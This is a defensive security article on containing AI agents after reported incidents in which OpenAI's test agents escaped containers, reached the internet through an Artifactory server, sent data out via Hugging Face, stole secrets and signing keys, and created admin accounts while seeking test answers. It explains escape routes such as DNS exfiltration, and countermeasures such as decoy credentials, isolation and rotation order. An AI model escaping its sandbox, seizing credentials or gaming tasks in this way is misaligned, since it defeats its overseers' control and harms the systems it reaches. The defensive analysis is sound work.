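A stricter design uses two servers. One has internet access and downloads and checks packages. The other has no route to the internet and gives the approved packages to internal machines. An attacker who takes over the inner server still can't use it to reach the internet. However, developers have to wait for a person or program to approve each new package.

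Attackers can also send data out through the permitted sites, as OpenAI's agents did through Hugging Face's public datasets, so the firewall should allow downloads but block uploads where it can tell them apart. It should also block the repository from reaching internal services that trust any request from inside the network, especially the cloud's metadata service.

### OpenAI's redesign

OpenAI started with emergency measures on July 20. It blocked all outgoing traffic from its research containers, moved each one into a small virtual machine and cut off Artifactory. Its August report describes a permanent design for risky workloads.

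| Weakness in the summer | What OpenAI is changing | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agents reached the internet through Artifactory | Risky workloads get no direct or indirect internet access | They can still use a web cache |
| The firewall trusted Artifactory | Separate network controls on the sandbox and the cluster | Both could trust the same server |
| Agents escaped from a container | Virtual machines for risky code | A flaw in the virtual machine software |
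| Agents opened their own routes into the cloud | Workloads can't change their network rules | A stolen administrator credential |
| People saw warnings but let the tests continue | Tools to stop a type of test everywhere | Someone still has to recognise the problem |

The two network layers need to be independent. If each misses one attack in a hundred and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss one in 10,000. But if both let traffic through to the same package server, a flaw in that server lets an attacker past both. If they share an administrator account, anyone who steals it can switch off both.

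Blocking web traffic isn't enough to keep data from leaving an isolated environment. The SANS Internet Storm Center describes how the security company Check Point got data out of the environment where ChatGPT runs code. That environment blocked web connections but allowed DNS lookups, which find the internet address for a domain name. Check Point put the data in the names, and the lookups carried it to an outside server. It could also send commands back the same way. OpenAI fixed the flaw in February 2026, and there was no sign that anyone had abused it.

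Virtual machines protect the host better than containers do. Containers share the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a kernel flaw can let a program escape its container. OpenAI's agents escaped this way on July 19. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in it still needs another flaw to reach the host.

Companies that don't use AI agents need such isolation too. Kaspersky lists document converters, image processors and programs that handle uploads, which all open files from strangers. These programs should have almost no network access and, like malware scanners, no stored secrets.

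The web cache is the least convincing part of OpenAI's plan. In May, agents used the earlier web cache to set up their relay on Hugging Face. OpenAI has since restricted access to it, but the new design still lets some workloads use the cache, and others may load live pages if OpenAI approves. The cache needs the same scrutiny that Artifactory should have received.

The August report describes much of the design as work in progress and gives no test results. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that the METR and Redwood researchers who reviewed the incident don't think better security controls alone will prevent similar ones as agents become more capable.

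OpenAI is also trying to make its own agents less likely to attack. Its preliminary experiments suggest that the instructions and software it uses in its products can reduce attempts to break into infrastructure more than 100-fold. Unsolvable tasks were another cause of these attempts. The 22% of ExploitGym tasks that no model had ever solved accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A company that runs its own agents can fix or remove such tasks, but this won't stop an outside attacker.

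### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential is a fake key that a company leaves where an intruder would look, such as a settings file or secret store. Any attempt to use it sets off an alarm. False alarms are rare because no legitimate program uses the key. OpenAI plans to add tripwires of this kind to its research environment.

Automated attackers seem particularly likely to use decoy credentials because they collect and test credentials in bulk. In the Sysdig case, a decoy next to the real cloud keys might have raised an alarm at 19:26:31, six minutes before the attacker copied the database. But the attacker might have tried the real key first and never used the decoy. Decoys also can't detect someone who exploits a flaw without using a stolen credential.

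Real credentials can raise similar alarms. The Sysdig attacker sent 12 requests for secrets from 11 addresses in 22 seconds, too few per address to look unusual. Tracking requests by key would have shown one key in use from 11 addresses. Elastic, which sells security monitoring, has a rule for this pattern. Kaspersky also recommends an alert when someone uses an internal machine's credential from outside, as the agents did at Hugging Face.

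### How fast the response has to be

A company with a good on-call team might take 30 minutes to respond to an alarm: 5 for it to reach an engineer, 15 for the engineer to decide that it is real, and 10 to disable the credentials. These figures are invented, but few companies would do better at night. The table compares this response with three attacks, assuming that the alarm sounds at the starting point shown.

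| Attack | Starting point | Main loss | Time between | 30-minute response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sysdig's case, May 10 | First use of a stolen cloud key, 19:26 | Database, 19:32 | 6 minutes | Too late |
| OpenAI, July 19 | Security alert, 12:03 | 956 stored secrets, 14:43 | 2 hours 40 minutes | In time |
| Hugging Face, July 11 | First command on a worker, 16:07 | Administrator rights, 22:43 | 6 hours 36 minutes | In time |

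At Hugging Face, agents obtained four important credentials between the first command and the use of administrator rights, or one every 100 minutes on average. A response after 30 minutes might have come before they obtained any. At that rate, a ten-hour overnight delay would have given them time to obtain about six.

OpenAI's response on July 19 took 5 hours and 34 minutes from the alert to the first shutdowns. Its new targets for alerts about model behaviour allow 30 minutes to notify staff, who then have another 30 to rule out a false alarm before they should pause the activity. If these targets had applied to that alert, the tests would have stopped by about 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before agents read the stored secrets.

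Even those targets are too slow for an attack like the one Sysdig recorded, so the company needs some automatic responses. Disabling a real key automatically is safe enough if only one program uses it, because a false alarm interrupts only that program. If 50 programs share the key, a false alarm stops all of them, and administrators will be reluctant to automate the response. When a decoy triggers an alert, the system should disable the real credentials stored beside it and disconnect the machine that held them.

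Unlike most victims, OpenAI could stop the attackers by stopping its own tests. An agent created an Artifactory administrator account on the afternoon of July 19, and OpenAI did not delete it until 00:55 on July 20, more than seven hours after the first shutdowns. An outside attacker could have used the account throughout that time.

### An order that keeps the intruder out

Aqua replaced credentials over several days, which probably let attackers keep their access to Trivy. The wfx-loot script created new access that ordinary credential rotation would not remove. The order below is meant to prevent both problems, and the times are suggestions for a company with one affected network.

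1. **First 30 minutes:** disconnect the affected machines but leave them running, so that the evidence survives and a program like ChainDrop's can't react when a token stops working.
2. **First hour:** from a clean computer, disable every credential that can create or read other credentials. These include signing keys, cloud administrator keys, logins to the secret store, private-network keys and tokens that can change build pipelines. End any sessions that are already open, because changing a password may not close them.
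3. **Same day:** search for what the intruder added, such as accounts, cloud keys, changed access rules, registered devices and running programs. Remove all of it, using the cloud provider's logs to look beyond the machines that raised the alarm.
4. **Same day or the next:** rebuild the affected machines from clean copies. Clear package caches and shared storage as well.
5. **Only then:** create new secrets and give them only to the rebuilt systems.
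6. **Afterwards:** keep the old credentials disabled and set an alarm for any attempt to use them, which would show that someone still has a copy.

Step 2 causes the most disruption, since releases and some services stop until step 5. Replacing credentials one at a time, as Aqua did, avoids this but may let the intruder steal the replacements. A key that gives access to nothing else, such as one for a weather service, can be replaced later.

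OpenAI's second takeover on July 19 shows why steps 2 and 4 matter, because a signing key that agents had stolen unnoticed was still valid and in the cache. A company that knows an intruder had administrator rights on a repository should assume the intruder copied the signing key and replace it, even without evidence of theft.

### Using AI for defence

Automated attack tests are useful because configurations change constantly. A company may verify in January that its test machines can't reach the internet, and an administrator may add an exception in February. An AI agent that tries to get out every day could find the exception within hours, whereas a yearly security test might miss it for months. OpenAI is building such agents to attack its own research environment. If an agent finds no way out, that rules out only the methods it tried. The July break-ins also began as tests of hacking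 ability, so a testing agent needs to be confined as strictly as an attacker.

Hatagale proposes testing alarms against the actions that Hugging Face published. A team would replay them on a test copy of its network and note which action triggers the first alarm. The agents averaged about 320 actions an hour on July 11. At that pace, an alarm at action 11,000 would come about 22 hours later than one at action 4,000. This test would let a team improve its alarms without waiting for a real attack, but the team might tune them to one intruder.

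AI can also sort alerts and group related ones. Hugging Face's system detected the July attack but didn't page anyone, so this kind of triage works only if it can wake a person up. Elastic sells a similar feature and demonstrated it with mock data based on the same break-in, but this is weak evidence because Elastic already knew what the attack looked like. Logs also contain text that the attacker wrote, which could include instructions meant to mislead the model, so it is safer to let the model raise an alert's priority but not dismiss alerts on its own.

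The case for running a model on the company's own machines is stronger for investigations, because commercial models refused much of Hugging Face's work. Hatagale reports that Hugging Face instead used a compressed version of GLM-5.2, which needs less computing power than the full model. The SANS Internet Storm Center advises teams that plan to rely on a commercial model to test it on real malicious material before an incident. A small company that can't run its own model could arrange in advance for an incident-response firm to do the analysis.

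### Which measures have the best evidence

The strongest evidence that a security measure works comes from attacks in which someone saw it stop the attacker. Attacks that were worse because the measure was missing are weaker evidence, since another weakness might have led to the same result.

| Rank | Measure | Best evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minimal rights | Stopped OpenAI's agents in Kubernetes and cloud accounts | The agents got round some limits with other credentials |
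| 2 | No useful secrets where untrusted files run | 14 of the 15 scanners that installed mlflow-ui apparently exposed nothing useful | Little is known about how the 14 were set up |
| 3 | Limits on outgoing traffic | OpenAI's firewall blocked a direct connection | No published test of its two-layer design |
| 4 | Short lifetimes | Backstage's tokens expired when each job finished | Malware in a pipeline can request new ones |
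| 5 | Separate credentials | Shared ones helped agents at OpenAI and Hugging Face | No clear case of separation stopping an attack |
| 6 | No anonymous access, fixed sources for repositories | OpenAI's agents exploited the lack of both | Flaws can bypass the repository's own settings |
| 7 | AI for investigation and alerts | Hugging Face's investigation | One company's estimate of the time saved |
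| 8 | Decoys and continuous attack tests | Sound reasoning, but no catch in these cases | Almost everything |

The measures are ranked by evidence, not value for money. Decoys come last, but they cost little and could reveal an intruder that every other measure had missed. The ranking also understates the importance of separate credentials, because automatic revocation depends on them.

The evidence comes from a handful of incidents, and much of it from companies describing their own failures or selling a remedy. In July, the SANS Internet Storm Center advised treating OpenAI's account as marketing until others had corroborated it. Hugging Face's logs and HiddenLayer's files have since confirmed much of the attack, but not how well OpenAI's new controls work. The agents in that attack were searching for test answers, and a criminal who wanted to destroy data or demand a ransom might behave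 differently. Companies rarely publish attacks that their defences stopped, so a measure that works well may leave little public evidence.
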